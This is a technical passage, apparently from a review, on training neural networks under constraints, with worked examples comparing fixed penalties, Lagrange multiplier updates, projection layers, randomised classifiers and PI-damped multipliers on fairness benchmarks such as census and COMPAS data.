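| Fixed penalty, weight 2.15 | 0 of 20 | 75% | 74% |
| Adjusted multiplier | 15 of 20 | 70% | 84% |

The other five step sizes were too small for the multiplier to grow in time. The ten-point difference in accuracy overstates the advantage of the constraint, because the penalised model exceeds the requirement. The multiplier settled at 1.83, between two of the weights tried, so a fixed weight of 1.83 would probably have worked as well. Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer search might find such a weight. The experiment does show that a developer can choose the step size far less carefully than the weight.

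Earlier versions required 70% of the predictions to be class 0. That share has no useful gradient, so a fixed penalty could not act on it directly. The new requirement makes the comparison fairer, but it is a different requirement. The constrained model gets 15.75% of the points wrong. Even if every error assigned a class 1 point to class 0, only 65.75% of its predictions would be class 0, so it would fail the original test.

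Each constrained run took slightly longer than a penalised one. The median time rose from 5.40 to 5.68 seconds (5.2%) for the linear classifier and from 8.17 to 8.30 minutes (1.6%) for the digit classifier. Both increases are about as large as the variation between runs. A search of seven penalised runs of the digit classifier would take about 57 minutes, so avoiding it saves much more time than the constraint adds, unless the multiplier updates also need a long search.

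A model's sensitivity to the penalty weight varies by problem. *Sample-wise Constrained Learning via a Sequential Penalty Approach* (2026) reports that changing the weight by a factor of ten greatly altered a network that both classified and reconstructed images. In *Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Nonlinear Equality and Inequality Constraints* (2025), a larger weight steadily reduced the constraint violation and increased the error in one problem, but made little difference in another.

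### Penalising only the excess

A fixed penalty on the constraint quantity keeps pushing it down after the model has met the limit. Adding w·max(0, R₁(θ) − c) to the main loss instead penalises only the excess over the limit. Ramirez and colleagues' argument does not cover this older kind of penalty, which is much less sensitive to the weight w. For (x − 2)² with the limit x ≤ 1, every weight above 2 gives exactly x = 1, whereas an ordinary penalty with a weight of 3 gave x = 0.5.

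*Beyond Distribution Matching* (2026) states that, in general, the minimisers of the penalised loss are exactly the solutions of the constrained problem if the duality gap is zero and the weight is larger than the optimal multiplier. The developer then needs only an upper bound on the multiplier. However, the excess must enter the loss unsquared. With a squared excess, the minimiser in the same example is (2 + w)/(1 + w), which is above 1 for every finite weight w.

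The cosine example has a duality gap, but a penalty on the excess can still solve it. With penalty weight w, the loss is 0.866 at π/6 and w/2 at π/2, so π/6 is the global minimum when w is above 1.73. Gradient descent may still miss it. With w = 2, a run that starts above x = 1.11 converges to π/2.

Wiedemann, Jacquier and Gonon (2026), in *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints*, compared several methods on fitting a curve that must never slope downwards. They enforced the requirement at 200 locations, checked it at 10,000, and trained each method from 100 random starts. A penalty on the size of the violation, with a weight that changed during training, produced a curve with no violations in 2 of the 100 runs. Plain multiplier updates also succeeded in 2 runs, but violated the requirement at 2% of locations on average, compared with 0.6% for the penalty. An augmented Lagrangian, which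 combines multipliers with a squared penalty, succeeded in 73 runs.

They attribute the violations to drift. Once the curve slopes upwards at a point, the penalty there has no gradient and the multiplier goes to zero. Later steps can then make the curve slope downwards again. The violations were small, but some uses, such as a safety certificate for a controller, allow none. The result also weakens any general claim that multipliers are better than penalties, because the simplest multiplier method did worse here than a penalty with an adjustable weight.

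### The case for a fixed penalty

With a fixed penalty, the developer adds one term to the loss, keeps the usual optimiser and learning-rate schedule, and has no multipliers to monitor. A few trial runs may well be enough to find an acceptable model.

Experience with training one network for several tasks supports this. *AutoScale* (2025) notes that weighted sums of task losses miss the non-convex parts of the trade-off curve, yet match or beat more specialised methods in many large experiments. In these problems, however, the aim is to do well on every task, and no task has a limit it must meet. The findings are a good reason to use weighted sums for balancing goals, but they provide little evidence about whether weighted sums can meet a stated limit.

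Penalties also suit preferences that have no natural limit. A developer who wants a chatbot to be brief has no reason to accept answers of 199 words and reject those of 201. A constraint would also do nothing to shorten answers further once they were under the limit. For some safety metrics this is a drawback, because less harm is better even below the permitted level. A developer can then use both, with a constraint to set the maximum and a small penalty to reduce harm further.

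Ramirez and colleagues add that a fixed penalty weakens accountability because training with it involves no stated limit. This objection is less convincing than the others, since a developer can publish a limit, train with a penalty, and reject every model that exceeds the limit. But the limit doesn't guide training, so the developer may have to reject many models before finding one that meets the limit. With either method, a model that meets the limit on training data may still exceed it on new data.

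### Meeting the requirement by design

Some requirements can be built into the network's architecture, which makes violations impossible and removes the need for a penalty or a multiplier. For the curve that must never slope downwards, Wiedemann and colleagues also tested a network that restricts the signs of its weights and uses only increasing activation functions. It had no violations in any of the 100 runs. Its average error was 0.085, compared with 0.091 to 0.096 for the methods that enforced the requirement through training, and it trained faster than the penalised network. But such architectures exist only for a few simple properties, and the restrictions can make a network harder to train.

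Another approach is projection, which replaces a forbidden output with the nearest permitted one. Suppose a network divides a budget between two uses, and the shares must not add up to more than 1. If it outputs 0.8 and 0.6, the total is 0.4 too high, so a final layer subtracts 0.2 from each and returns 0.6 and 0.4. For a general linear constraint a·y ≤ b on an output y, the projection is

y − max(0, a·y − b) a/‖a‖².

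If this layer is present during training, the network learns to work with it. *Pinet* (2025) describes a projection layer that can follow any network. *CAffNet* (2026) uses an explicit formula to handle any number of linear constraints that change with the input, and the network can still approximate any permitted function. Nonlinear constraints often have no projection that can be computed quickly. *HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) instead corrects the output repeatedly, using a linear approximation of the constraints each time, and proves that under certain regularity conditions this brings the violation below any chosen tolerance.

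Counterfactual invariance can also hold by design. Suppose ρ switches the recorded gender and applying it twice restores the original input. If the prediction is the average of f(x) and f(ρ(x)), it is the same for x and ρ(x), whatever the network f has learned. Each prediction then requires evaluating f twice.

Enforcing a requirement exactly can still hurt performance on the main task. A developer can reach any density by deleting the smallest parts of a trained network. When Gallego-Posada and colleagues did this on ImageNet at 50% density, the error rose to 99.75%, and 20 more rounds of training reduced it to 29.16%. Constrained training had reached an error of 27.89% without those extra rounds.

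Most of the safety and fairness requirements in this field are averages over a population. A layer that processes one output at a time cannot guarantee them, because it has no information about how many people in each group the model will accept. But a developer can often meet requirements on group acceptance and error rates by adjusting the decisions after training. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) took the most accurate unconstrained model and gave each group its own cut-off. On all the datasets tested, this matched or beat the other fairness methods at every level of violation. The method needs each person's group at the time of the decision, which may be unavailable or unlawful to use, and the evidence comes from tabular personal data, not images or text.

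### A decision rule

In the framework of Ramirez and colleagues, one first decides whether the quantity is a preference or a requirement, then considers the problem's structure and scale. The following procedure adds the evidence on cut-offs and on penalties for the excess.

1. If nobody can name a value at which the model becomes unacceptable, use a fixed penalty and choose the weight by comparing the resulting models.
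2. If the requirement applies to each output or to the parameters, and a suitable architecture or cheap projection exists, build it in. Compare the main loss with that of a model trained under a constraint, in case the restriction is costly.
3. If the requirement limits differences in decision rates between groups, and the group is known and lawful to use, first try separate cut-offs on an accurate unconstrained model.
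4. If the model is small, consider a classical solver such as sequential quadratic programming, which solves a series of simpler constrained problems. Each step costs too much for a large network.
5. Otherwise, train with adjustable multipliers. Begin with plain updates, and add damping or an augmented Lagrangian if the violation oscillates or keeps returning.
6. If a penalised model already meets the limit on held-out data, keep it as a baseline, and replace it only if constrained training gives a lower main loss at the same limit.

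## Running the training: how multipliers are updated

Training with adjustable multipliers alternates between updating the network and updating the multipliers. Chamon and Ribeiro give the algorithm in this form:

1. Choose a starting value for each multiplier λᵢ and a step size η.
2. Train the network on the Lagrangian at the current multipliers.
3. Measure each constraint's excess, eᵢ = Rᵢ(θ) − cᵢ.
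4. Replace λᵢ with λᵢ + ηeᵢ, or with zero if that sum is negative.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when the excesses and multipliers settle or the time runs out.

Step 4 rules out negative multipliers because a negative weight would reward the network for exceeding the limit. Under a pointwise constraint, the step size for each example's multiplier is η divided by the number of examples.

Take the earlier problem of minimising (x − 2)² subject to x ≤ 1, where the Lagrangian is smallest at x = 2 − λ/2. Starting from λ = 0 with η = 1, the first four updates are:

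| Update | λ | x after training | Excess x − 1 | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 1.75 | 1.125 | 0.125 | 1.875 |

Each update halves the distance to the correct multiplier, 2. All four values of x break the limit, so stopping early here gives a model that slightly violates it. A step size of 2 would reach the answer in one update, while a step size of 4 would make the multiplier alternate between 0 and 4 forever. With a step size of 5, the multiplier jumps to 5 and x falls to −0.5. The next update gives 5 − 7.5 = −2.5, which step 4 replaces with zero.

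### Full retraining and the shortcut

The table follows dual ascent, which retrains the network almost to the optimum before each multiplier update. Chamon and Ribeiro prove a guarantee for this method, assuming that the losses are convex and that each retraining comes within ρ of the lowest possible Lagrangian. With enough data and updates, the final Lagrangian is then close to the best feasible main risk, with high probability. The remaining error depends on ρ, the step size, the sample size and how well the network family can approximate the ideal function. But the network may still violate the constraints even when the Lagrangian is close to the best feasible risk. In the earlier problem of minimising x subject to x ≥ 1, the Lagrangian at the correct multiplier equals 1 for every x, feasible or not.

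Retraining a large network for every multiplier update takes too much computation, so most developers use gradient descent-ascent, which takes one gradient step on the network and one on the multipliers. In the simultaneous version, both steps use the current values. The alternating version that Ramirez and colleagues describe updates the multipliers first, then uses their new values in the network's step.

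The multiplier is now updated before the network has fully adjusted to its previous value. Suppose the same problem starts from x = 2 and λ = 0, with a step size of 0.1 for x and 0.5 for λ. After five simultaneous steps, λ is 2.28, which is above its correct value, but x has only fallen to 1.60. By the time x drops below the limit, at the tenth step, λ has reached 3.06. The oscillations die out in this example, but Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues (2025) warn in *Cooper* that the updates can diverge in general min-max problems of this kind.

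Chamon and Ribeiro state that their guarantee does not cover the shortcut. The update rule still implies that if a multiplier has stopped changing, either its constraint's excess is zero, or the excess is negative and the multiplier is zero. So once all the multipliers have stopped changing, the network satisfies its constraints on the data used to measure them. If the network's weights have stopped changing too, the gradient of the Lagrangian is zero, so the solution meets the standard first-order conditions for a constrained optimum.

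Those conditions can also hold at a point that is not a local minimum. *Stochastic Augmented Lagrangian Framework with Second-Order Convergence Guarantees for Nonconvex Expectation-Constrained Optimization* (2026) notes that most existing methods for non-convex problems with averaged constraints guarantee only that the conditions hold approximately. It proposes a method with a stronger guarantee based on second derivatives.

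### Starting values and step sizes

Chamon and Ribeiro start every multiplier at 1. A start at zero makes the first round of training unconstrained.

The right step size η depends on the units of the constraint and on how often the multipliers change. Suppose the excess stays near 0.05 and the multiplier needs to rise from 0 to 2. With η = 0.01, each update adds 0.0005, so this takes 4,000 updates. If an epoch (one pass through the training data) has 400 batches, that is ten epochs when the multiplier changes after every batch, but 4,000 epochs when it changes once per epoch. A developer who switches from one schedule to the other has to rescale η.

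In their experiment on gender and income, Chamon and Ribeiro updated the multipliers once per epoch for 300 epochs. They used Adam, a form of gradient descent that rescales each step by the recent size of the gradients, with step sizes of 0.1 for the network and 0.01 for the multipliers. The rescaling makes a multiplier move by roughly 0.01 per update whether the excess is large or small, as long as the excess keeps the same sign, so the multiplier can move only about 3 over the whole run. Cooper's example code updates the multiplier after every batch, using Adam with a step size of 0.001 for the network and plain gradient steps with a step size of 0.01 for the multiplier.

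### Small groups and biased measurements

Updating the multipliers after every batch means estimating each excess from a small random sample. If a group makes up 2% of the data, a batch of 128 contains two or three of its members on average, and about one batch in thirteen contains none, which leaves the constraint undefined. Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025), in *humancompatible.train*, avoid this by drawing the same number of people from every group for each batch. The main loss must then be computed on a separate batch or reweighted, because otherwise training minimises an average in which a group of 2% counts as much as one of 60%.

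Random errors in a simple difference, such as a_A − a_B, average out over many updates, but they don't if the constraint applies a non-linear function, such as the absolute value, to the averages. Suppose a classifier accepts half of each group and a batch contains 16 people from each. The measured difference is zero on average, but its absolute value averages 0.14. Under a limit of 0.05, the multiplier would keep rising by about 0.09η per update although the classifier treats the groups alike. Using four times as many people per batch would only halve the average absolute difference.

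The remedy is to write two constraints, a_A − a_B ≤ 0.05 and a_B − a_A ≤ 0.05, each of which correctly shows slack of 0.05 on average. Some upward bias remains, because a noisy batch can raise a multiplier above zero but can't lower it below zero.

The bias shrinks faster for smoother functions. *Stochastic Penalty-Barrier Method for Constrained Machine Learning* (Bosák, Kliachkin and colleagues, 2026) passes each excess through a convex curve before it enters the Lagrangian, and shows that the resulting bias is at most v/(2Bp), where v is the variance of the constraint quantity between examples, B is the batch size and p sets how sharply the curve bends. With v = 0.25 and B = 32, the bound is 0.004 for p = 1 and 0.039 for p = 0.1. In this method the bias makes the constraints stricter, so any network that meets the distorted limits also meets the true ones, but the stricter limits may exclude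 networks with a lower main loss.

### Other ways to take a step

The smoothed and linearised augmented Lagrangian method keeps the multipliers and adds two terms to the loss. The first is a squared penalty on the constraint violation, which acts before the multiplier has had time to grow. The second is (μ/2)‖θ − z‖², where z is a running average of past parameters, which discourages sudden changes in the parameters θ. The method is called "linearised" because it takes a single gradient step instead of doing a full minimisation. The gradient of the squared penalty contains the product of the constraint's value and its gradient. Estimating both from one batch would bias this product, so the method draws two independent batches. *Stochastic Smoothed Primal-Dual Algorithms for Nonconvex Optimization with Linear Inequality Constraints* (2025) introduced the method for constraints that, unlike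 fairness constraints on a network, are linear in the parameters.

The switching subgradient method has no multipliers. At each step it estimates the constraint, then takes a step on the main loss if the violation is within a small tolerance, or a step that reduces the violation if it isn't. (A subgradient extends the gradient to functions with kinks.) In the running example, with a step size of 0.1 and no tolerance, x comes down to 1, jumps to 1.2 on a main-loss step, and needs two constraint steps to return. This cycle repeats, so x is over the limit two-thirds of the time. Shrinking the steps over time reduces the violations. *First-Order Methods for Nonsmooth Nonconvex Functional Constrained Optimization* (2022) applies the same rule to a series of easier, strongly convex problems.

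The stochastic ghost method chooses each step by solving a small optimisation problem. It approximates the main loss with a quadratic function and the constraints with linear ones, then finds the short step that minimises this quadratic within the linear constraints. When the current network violates a constraint, the method relaxes the linear constraints so that some short step always satisfies them, while still aiming to reduce the violation. The name comes from a penalty function that appears in the convergence proof but the algorithm never computes.

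Solving this small problem on a batch gives a biased step. Suppose the best step has length 1 and the constraint allows steps up to exactly 1, but the limit estimated from a batch is 0.8 or 1.2 equally often. The computed step is 0.8 in the first case and still 1 in the second, so the average is 0.9. The method corrects the bias by solving the problem four times: on one example, on a batch of random size, and on each half of that batch. The correction is the difference between the full-batch step and the average of the two half-batch steps, divided by the probability of drawing that batch size.

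*Ghost Stochastic Approximation for Nonconvex Optimization with Expectation Constraints* (Choudhary, Facchinei and colleagues, 2023; version dated 30 November 2026) proves that the constraint violation tends to zero. The proof requires smooth functions, parameters that stay bounded, and an unbiased step with bounded variance. The paper also gives an example in which the correction cannot have both finite variance and finite average computation, even though the constraint is a simple linear one. The experiments include practical variants that the theorem does not cover.

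### A benchmark on census data

Kliachkin and colleagues built their benchmark on US Census records, from which users can define up to 5.7 billion protected subgroups. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. In the first experiment, they used data on 17,917 people from Oklahoma, training a small network on 80% of it and keeping the rest for validation and testing. They limited the difference in loss between white and non-white people to 0.005 and removed race from the inputs. They tuned each method on validation data and ran it ten times.

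They compared the constrained methods with unconstrained training and with a penalty for differences in accuracy, taken from the fairness library Fairret. The fairness scores below are half the gap between the two groups in the relevant rates, so lower is fairer. Independence concerns acceptance rates, separation concerns error rates, and sufficiency concerns the reliability of a given prediction.

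| Method | Test error | Independence | Separation | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 20.9% | 0.098 | 0.155 | 0.061 |
| Fairret penalty | 21.1% | 0.091 | 0.141 | 0.056 |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 24.4% | 0.058 | 0.114 | 0.221 |
| Smoothed augmented Lagrangian | 22.3% | 0.083 | 0.108 | 0.046 |
| Switching | 21.2% | 0.103 | 0.168 | 0.066 |
| Ghost | 23.9% | 0.086 | 0.123 | 0.057 |

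The smoothed method gives the best compromise. It improves all three scores and lowers accuracy by 1.4 points, which is less than the variation between runs. Kliachkin and colleagues say that the unsmoothed version achieves a similar compromise and that the test results resemble the training results. They do not on sufficiency, where the unsmoothed version's score rises from 0.057 in training to 0.221 on test data.

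The switching method met the constraint best, but its decisions were slightly less fair than those of the unconstrained network. This happened because most of the probabilities predicted by the network it trained were near 0.5, which gives everyone a similar, high loss. The two groups' losses were therefore almost equal, but the decisions still depended on which side of 0.5 each person's probability fell.

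The ghost method had the noisiest runs and the most settings to tune. It picks its batch size at random, and in the benchmark each possible size was 0.6 times as likely as the size half as large. The average size is finite only if this ratio is below one half, so unless the code capped the size, the expected computation per step was infinite.

The second experiment used data from Virginia, with five marital-status groups and a limit of 0.05 on each group's deviation from the average loss. The validation results, after runs of one minute, give a mixed picture of constraints against penalties:

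| Method and setting | Validation loss | Largest violation |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.432 | 0.075 |
| Penalty, weight 0.3 | 0.475 | 0.030 |
| Penalty, weight 0.4 | 0.512 | 0.001 |
| Penalty, weight 0.5 | 0.550 | 0.000 |
| Smoothed augmented Lagrangian, four settings | 0.530 to 0.542 | 0.000 |
| Switching, chosen setting | 0.519 | 0.001 |

The best penalty weight achieved a lower loss than the smoothed method at almost the same violation. However, the smoothed method worked at all four settings, whereas a small change in the penalty weight either broke the limit or raised the loss. On test data, the penalised model eventually exceeded the limit for divorced people. These results come from small networks run on a laptop, so they are weak evidence about large models.

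Bosák and colleagues, who include several of the benchmark's creators, later tested harder problems. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of photographs, they used 9,900 constraints to limit the difference in loss between every pair of classes. The smoothed and switching methods met these constraints with training losses of 4.58 and 4.59. Random guessing gives a loss of ln 100, or about 4.61, so these networks had learned almost nothing. Unconstrained training also met every constraint on the training data, with a loss of nearly zero, so a network could satisfy the constraints and still fit the data well.

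The penalty-barrier method reached a loss of 0.001 on the same problem. It multiplies each multiplier by a factor above 1 when the network exceeds the limit and below 1 when the network is under it, then averages the result with the old value. Multipliers must start above zero because a multiplier at zero would stay there. The comparison somewhat favours the penalty-barrier method, because Bosák and colleagues tried 360 settings for it and 100 for the smoothed method, and reported only training results.

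### No guarantee for the general problem

Kliachkin and colleagues reviewed the convergence proofs for these and other algorithms and found none that covers the general problem, in which the main loss and the constraints are averages estimated from samples and are neither convex nor smooth. Most of the proofs assume the constraints can be computed exactly. The smoothed method's proof requires linear constraints, and the ghost method's requires smooth functions. The switching method's proof allows kinks but requires weak convexity, meaning that adding a large enough quadratic makes the function convex.

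Bosák and colleagues show that even a network with a single ReLU unit, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise, can violate weak convexity. If the unit's input starts negative for every example, all the gradients are zero, and the smoothed, switching and penalty-barrier methods never update the network, however far it is from feasible. Ordinary training also gets stuck at such a point, but large networks rarely have all their units in this state. The example therefore rules out a guarantee that these methods always reach a feasible point, but it doesn't show that they fail in practice. Bosák and colleagues prove that their own method converges to a stationary point of a modified Lagrangian, but not that this point is feasible.

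### Software and warning signs

Cooper works with PyTorch, the most widely used deep learning library in research. The developer writes a function that returns the main loss and each constraint's excess, and chooses one optimiser for the network and another for the multipliers. Cooper offers simultaneous and alternating updates, augmented Lagrangians, and Cotter and colleagues' method of training the network on a surrogate while updating the multipliers with the true rate. It saves the multipliers separately from the network, so a developer who saves only the network will restart an interrupted run with the wrong multipliers.

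TensorFlow Constrained Optimization (TFCO), the library on which Cooper was modeled, was no longer actively maintained by 2025, according to Gallego-Posada and colleagues. The benchmark's package, humancompatible.train, uses PyTorch, as Cooper does. It adds a `dual_step()` call to update the multipliers alongside the usual `step()` for the network, and includes the tool for sampling groups equally.

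A training log should record the main loss, every excess and every multiplier, with the excesses measured now and then on the full training set as well as on batches. Large swings in both an excess and its multiplier usually call for damping or smaller multiplier steps. Other patterns have different causes:

| Pattern in the log | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Excess positive, multiplier stuck at zero | Wrong sign, or an optimiser that minimises over the multipliers | The excess is the measured value minus the limit, and the multiplier's optimiser maximises |
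| Excess positive, multiplier rising very slowly | Step size too small or updates too rare | Step size × typical excess × remaining updates |
| Excess level above zero, multiplier still climbing | Limit out of reach, or a stuck optimiser | A run that minimises the constraint quantity alone |
| Limits met, main loss near that of random guessing | Constraint steps overwhelm the main task | The unconstrained model's loss and its excesses |
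| Excess positive on batches, negative on the full set | A non-linear function of batch averages | Separate upper and lower limits, or larger batches |
| Multiplier drops abruptly to zero | A preset cap | The cap, which in the benchmark's smoothed method resets the multipliers |

Training a network to minimise only the constrained quantity tests whether the limit on that quantity can be met. If the quantity falls below the limit, some network satisfies that constraint, and the problem is either the settings or a conflict with another constraint. If it doesn't, the limit is probably too strict for the network or the data, although the optimiser may also have failed.

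## Getting one usable model when constraint satisfaction oscillates

If a multiplier stops changing altogether, the network meets its constraint on the training data. But a multiplier can hover so close to one value that it looks constant in the log while the network repeatedly violates the constraint.

This happens in the earlier problem of minimising cos x subject to sin x ≤ 0.5, for x between 0 and π/2. As with a fixed weight, the Lagrangian is lowest at π/2 when λ is below 1 and at 0 when λ is above 1. The excess, sin x − 0.5, is 0.5 at π/2 and −0.5 at 0. With a step size of 0.2, a multiplier of 0.95 rises to 1.05, then falls back to 0.95, and this cycle repeats forever. A smaller step size keeps the multiplier closer to 1, but x still jumps between 0 and π/2 and never settles at the solution, π/6.

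The dual function is the lower of the Lagrangian's values at the two ends, which are λ/2 at π/2 and 1 − λ/2 at 0. It peaks at λ = 1 with a value of 0.5, well below the true optimum of 0.866. The peak is a kink, where the slope changes from 0.5 to −0.5. These slopes are the amounts by which the two minimisers exceed the limit, so the one at π/2 is 0.5 above it and the one at 0 is 0.5 below. The dual solution therefore describes the earlier half-and-half mixture of the two ends, which meets the limit only on average. Rahimi and colleagues explain that this obstacle is general, because without convexity, solving the dual problem determines only an average of constraint values over several near-minimisers. For the kernel models they study, the obstacle disappears if the dual function has no kink at its peak.

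Elenter and colleagues measured the oscillation on COMPAS. They required a small network's predictions to stay almost the same when a defendant's recorded gender or race changed. After accuracy levelled off, the network violated at least one constraint in 85% of the iterations. With one exception, it violated each individual constraint in 30% to 45% of them. Four independent constraints, each violated 38% of the time, would produce the same 85%, so even moderate violation rates for individual constraints leave few iterations at which training could stop with all of them satisfied. Larger networks oscillated less, for reasons the next section explains.

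### Randomised models

Since the dual solution describes a mixture, one remedy is to deploy the mixture. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, build one by turning fairness constraints into costs on individual decisions. For demographic parity, the cost of accepting a member of group a changes by λ_a/p_a minus the sum of all the groups' multipliers, where p_a is the group's share of the data. (Here λ_a combines the multipliers of an upper and a lower limit, so it can be negative.)

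Suppose group A makes up 80% of applicants and the current classifier accepts its members too often, so λ_A is 0.2 and λ_B is 0. Accepting someone from A adds 0.05 to the loss, and accepting someone from B subtracts 0.2. A classifier that knows the group and minimises the total loss would accept people in A whose chance of repaying is above 52.5% and people in B whose chance is above 40%.

The algorithm trains a classifier on these costs, raises the multipliers of the constraints the classifier violates, and repeats. It stops when neither a new classifier nor new multipliers could improve on the averages so far by more than a tolerance τ. It returns a randomised model made up of all the trained classifiers. Apart from sampling error, the model's error rate is at most 2τ above that of the best fair mixture, and it exceeds the fairness limits by at most (1 + 2τ)/K, where K is a cap on the sum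 of the multipliers.

For parity between two groups, the method can take up to 16K² ln 5/τ² rounds. With K = 20 and τ = 0.05, that is about four million training runs, and the guarantee still allows a violation of 0.055. This bound is a worst case and doesn't predict actual training time. The guarantee also assumes that every round finds the classifier with the lowest cost, which can't be guaranteed for a neural network. Agarwal and colleagues tested the method with logistic regression and decision trees on four datasets, where it matched or beat three alternatives within statistical uncertainty. One of these alternatives adjusted the decisions of an unconstrained classifier after training, the approach that the later study of separate group cut-offs favoured.

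A randomised model can be more accurate than any single deterministic model that meets the same limit. Suppose applicants are split equally between groups A and B. The classifier cannot distinguish between members of A, half of whom would repay. B contains two equally common types, of whom 75% and 25% would repay. A deterministic classifier has to accept all of A or none of it, so exactly equal acceptance rates require it to do the same in B, and half of its decisions are wrong. A randomised classifier can accept each member of A with probability 1/2 and accept only the better type in B. It is wrong on half of A and a quarter of B, or 3/8 overall. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (2024) gives an example with the same error rates, 1/2 and 3/8.

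Storing hundreds of networks for one task is rarely practical. Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan (2018), in *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization*, reduce the number to at most m + 1, where m is the number of constraints. They save T models during training, measure the main loss and every excess for each, and then choose the probabilities p₁, …, p_T that

minimise the average main loss subject to an average excess of at most ε for each constraint.

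This is a linear programme because the objective and the constraints are all linear in the T probabilities. Some optimal solution lies at a corner of the permitted region, where at least T of the constraints hold with equality. At most m of these are limits on an excess, and one is the condition that the probabilities sum to 1. The remaining T − m − 1 or more each set a probability to zero, so at most m + 1 models have nonzero probability.

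Cotter and colleagues tried this on the Adult census data with linear classifiers. Among people who earned over $50,000, the classifier had to give each of four protected groups positive predictions at no less than 95% of the overall rate. They saved 100 models and used the linear programme to select three.

| Model | Test error | Rate for women, relative to overall | Rate for Black people, relative to overall |
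|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 14.2% | 89.5% | 81.6% |
| Surrogate for both updates, 100 models | 16.3% | 114% | 126% |
| Surrogate for both updates, 3 models | 15.5% | 106% | 111% |
| True rates for the multipliers, 100 models | 14.4% | 94.1% | 94.9% |
| True rates for the multipliers, 3 models | 14.2% | 94.4% | 94.9% |

With true rates in the multiplier updates, the three-model mixture was as accurate as the unconstrained classifier and came within a percentage point of the limit on test data. In a second experiment, a neural network was trained to recognise digits under four kinds of image corruption, and the linear programme kept only one model. That model's test errors were 1.62% to 1.67%, compared with 1.96% to 2.15% for the mixture of all 100. But the linear programme does not favour single models. In the cosine example it would return the mixture rather than x = π/6, because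 the mixture's average loss is lower.

The main objection to randomised models is that people with identical records can get different decisions by chance, and so can one person who applies twice. An applicant whom the model accepts half the time has an 87.5% chance of being accepted at least once in three attempts. Elenter and colleagues add that randomness makes decisions harder to explain.

A fixed rule can replace the random choice of model, for example by using a code computed from the applicant's data to select the model, so that the same record always gets the same decision. *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic* (Cotter, Gupta and Narasimhan, 2019) proves upper and lower bounds on how well a deterministic classifier can approximate a randomised one. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022) reports that Cotter and colleagues observed a drawback of their construction,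 which typically gives similar people very different predictions. The 2022 paper looks for deterministic classifiers that preserve both the overall rates and the similar treatment of similar people. Treating similar people similarly also makes it harder for applicants to change the decision by slightly altering their data.

Agarwal and colleagues' simpler way to get one model is to train a classifier at each point on a grid of multipliers and keep the one with the best trade-off. *FIFA* (2022) notes that this suits large models better, because a randomised model needs all its members at prediction time. The grid search did about as well as the mixture on test data, but the grid grows quickly with the number of groups. With four groups, it has three dimensions for demographic parity and six for equalised odds. Each grid point also amounts to a set of fixed penalty weights, so in the cosine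 example the search finds only the two ends.

### Choosing one saved model

A developer can also save the network at intervals, measure each version on held-out data, and deploy the best. In the cosine example, if the model is fully retrained before each multiplier update, the only candidates are the two ends. If x instead moves by small gradient steps, it passes close to π/6 on its way between the ends, and one of the saved versions may be nearly right.

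When a more accurate version of the model violates the limits more, the developer needs a rule for choosing between versions. *Two-Player Games* ranks the versions on the main loss and on each constraint's violation, scores each version by its worst rank, and picks the one with the lowest score. Suppose three versions have error rates of 14%, 14.5% and 16%, and exceed a limit by 0.04, 0.01 and 0. Their scores are 3, 2 and 3, so this rule picks the second, even though it exceeds the limit. If a requirement is not negotiable, the developer should first discard every version that violates it, then pick the remaining version with the lowest main loss.

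Cotter and colleagues compared the best iterate with the last one in seven experiments with non-differentiable constraints. The last was worse on test data in four and about the same in three. On COMPAS with one surrogate, taking the last iterate raised the test error from 31.1% to 32.3% and lowered the training violation only from 0.108 to 0.100. The last iterate did better in Elenter and colleagues' COMPAS experiment, where it was close to a random mixture of late iterates in both accuracy and constraint satisfaction, so frequent violations can evidently be small.

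Elenter and colleagues prove a guarantee for choosing instead the iterate whose multipliers gave the highest dual value. With enough updates, that value comes within about ηS²/2 + ρ of the maximum, where η is the step size, S² bounds the average sum of the squared excesses, and ρ is the error left by each retraining. In the cosine example with η = 0.2 and exact retraining, this bound is 0.2 × 0.25/2 = 0.025, and the dual function at λ = 0.95 falls short of its maximum of 0.5 by exactly that amount. But the minimiser at that λ is π/2, which breaks the limit. Near-optimal multipliers give a near-feasible network only if the network family is rich enough.

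Choosing among many saved versions also risks picking one that looks feasible only by chance on the held-out sample, so the final check needs data that was not used to make the choice.

### Damping the multipliers

Some oscillation has nothing to do with a duality gap. The plain update adds up all past excesses, so after a long violation the multiplier is large and stays large for a while after the network has met the limit. Engineers call this integral control, and they often steady it with a second term that responds to the latest change. The result is a PI (proportional-integral) controller. Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024), in *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*, analyse such updates for multipliers. In the simplest version, with e_t for the excess at step t,

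λ ← max(0, λ + ηe_t + κ(e_t − e_{t−1})).

Setting κ to zero gives the plain update. The table shows the updates with κ = 0 and κ = 0.4, for η = 0.1 and a previous excess of 0.10.

| New excess | Plain change in λ | PI change in λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | +0.012 | +0.020 |
| 0.09 | +0.009 | +0.005 |
| 0.05 | +0.005 | −0.015 |
| −0.02 | −0.002 | −0.050 |

When the violation shrinks quickly, as in the third row, the multiplier starts to fall before the network reaches the limit. In the running example of minimising (x − 2)² subject to x ≤ 1, plain simultaneous updates with step sizes of 0.1 and 0.5 took the multiplier to 3.06, above its correct value of 2. With κ = 2, the multiplier rises towards 2 without passing it, but x reaches the limit more slowly. After ten steps x is still 1.23, whereas plain updates had already taken it below 1.

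Momentum, a common way to speed up gradient descent, works against this. Sohrabi and colleagues prove that ordinary momentum on the multipliers amounts to a negative κ applied to a moving average of the excess. The multiplier then rises faster when the violation is shrinking. They tuned plain updates, momentum, Adam and PI control on a small linear classification problem, and only PI control reached the optimal multipliers.

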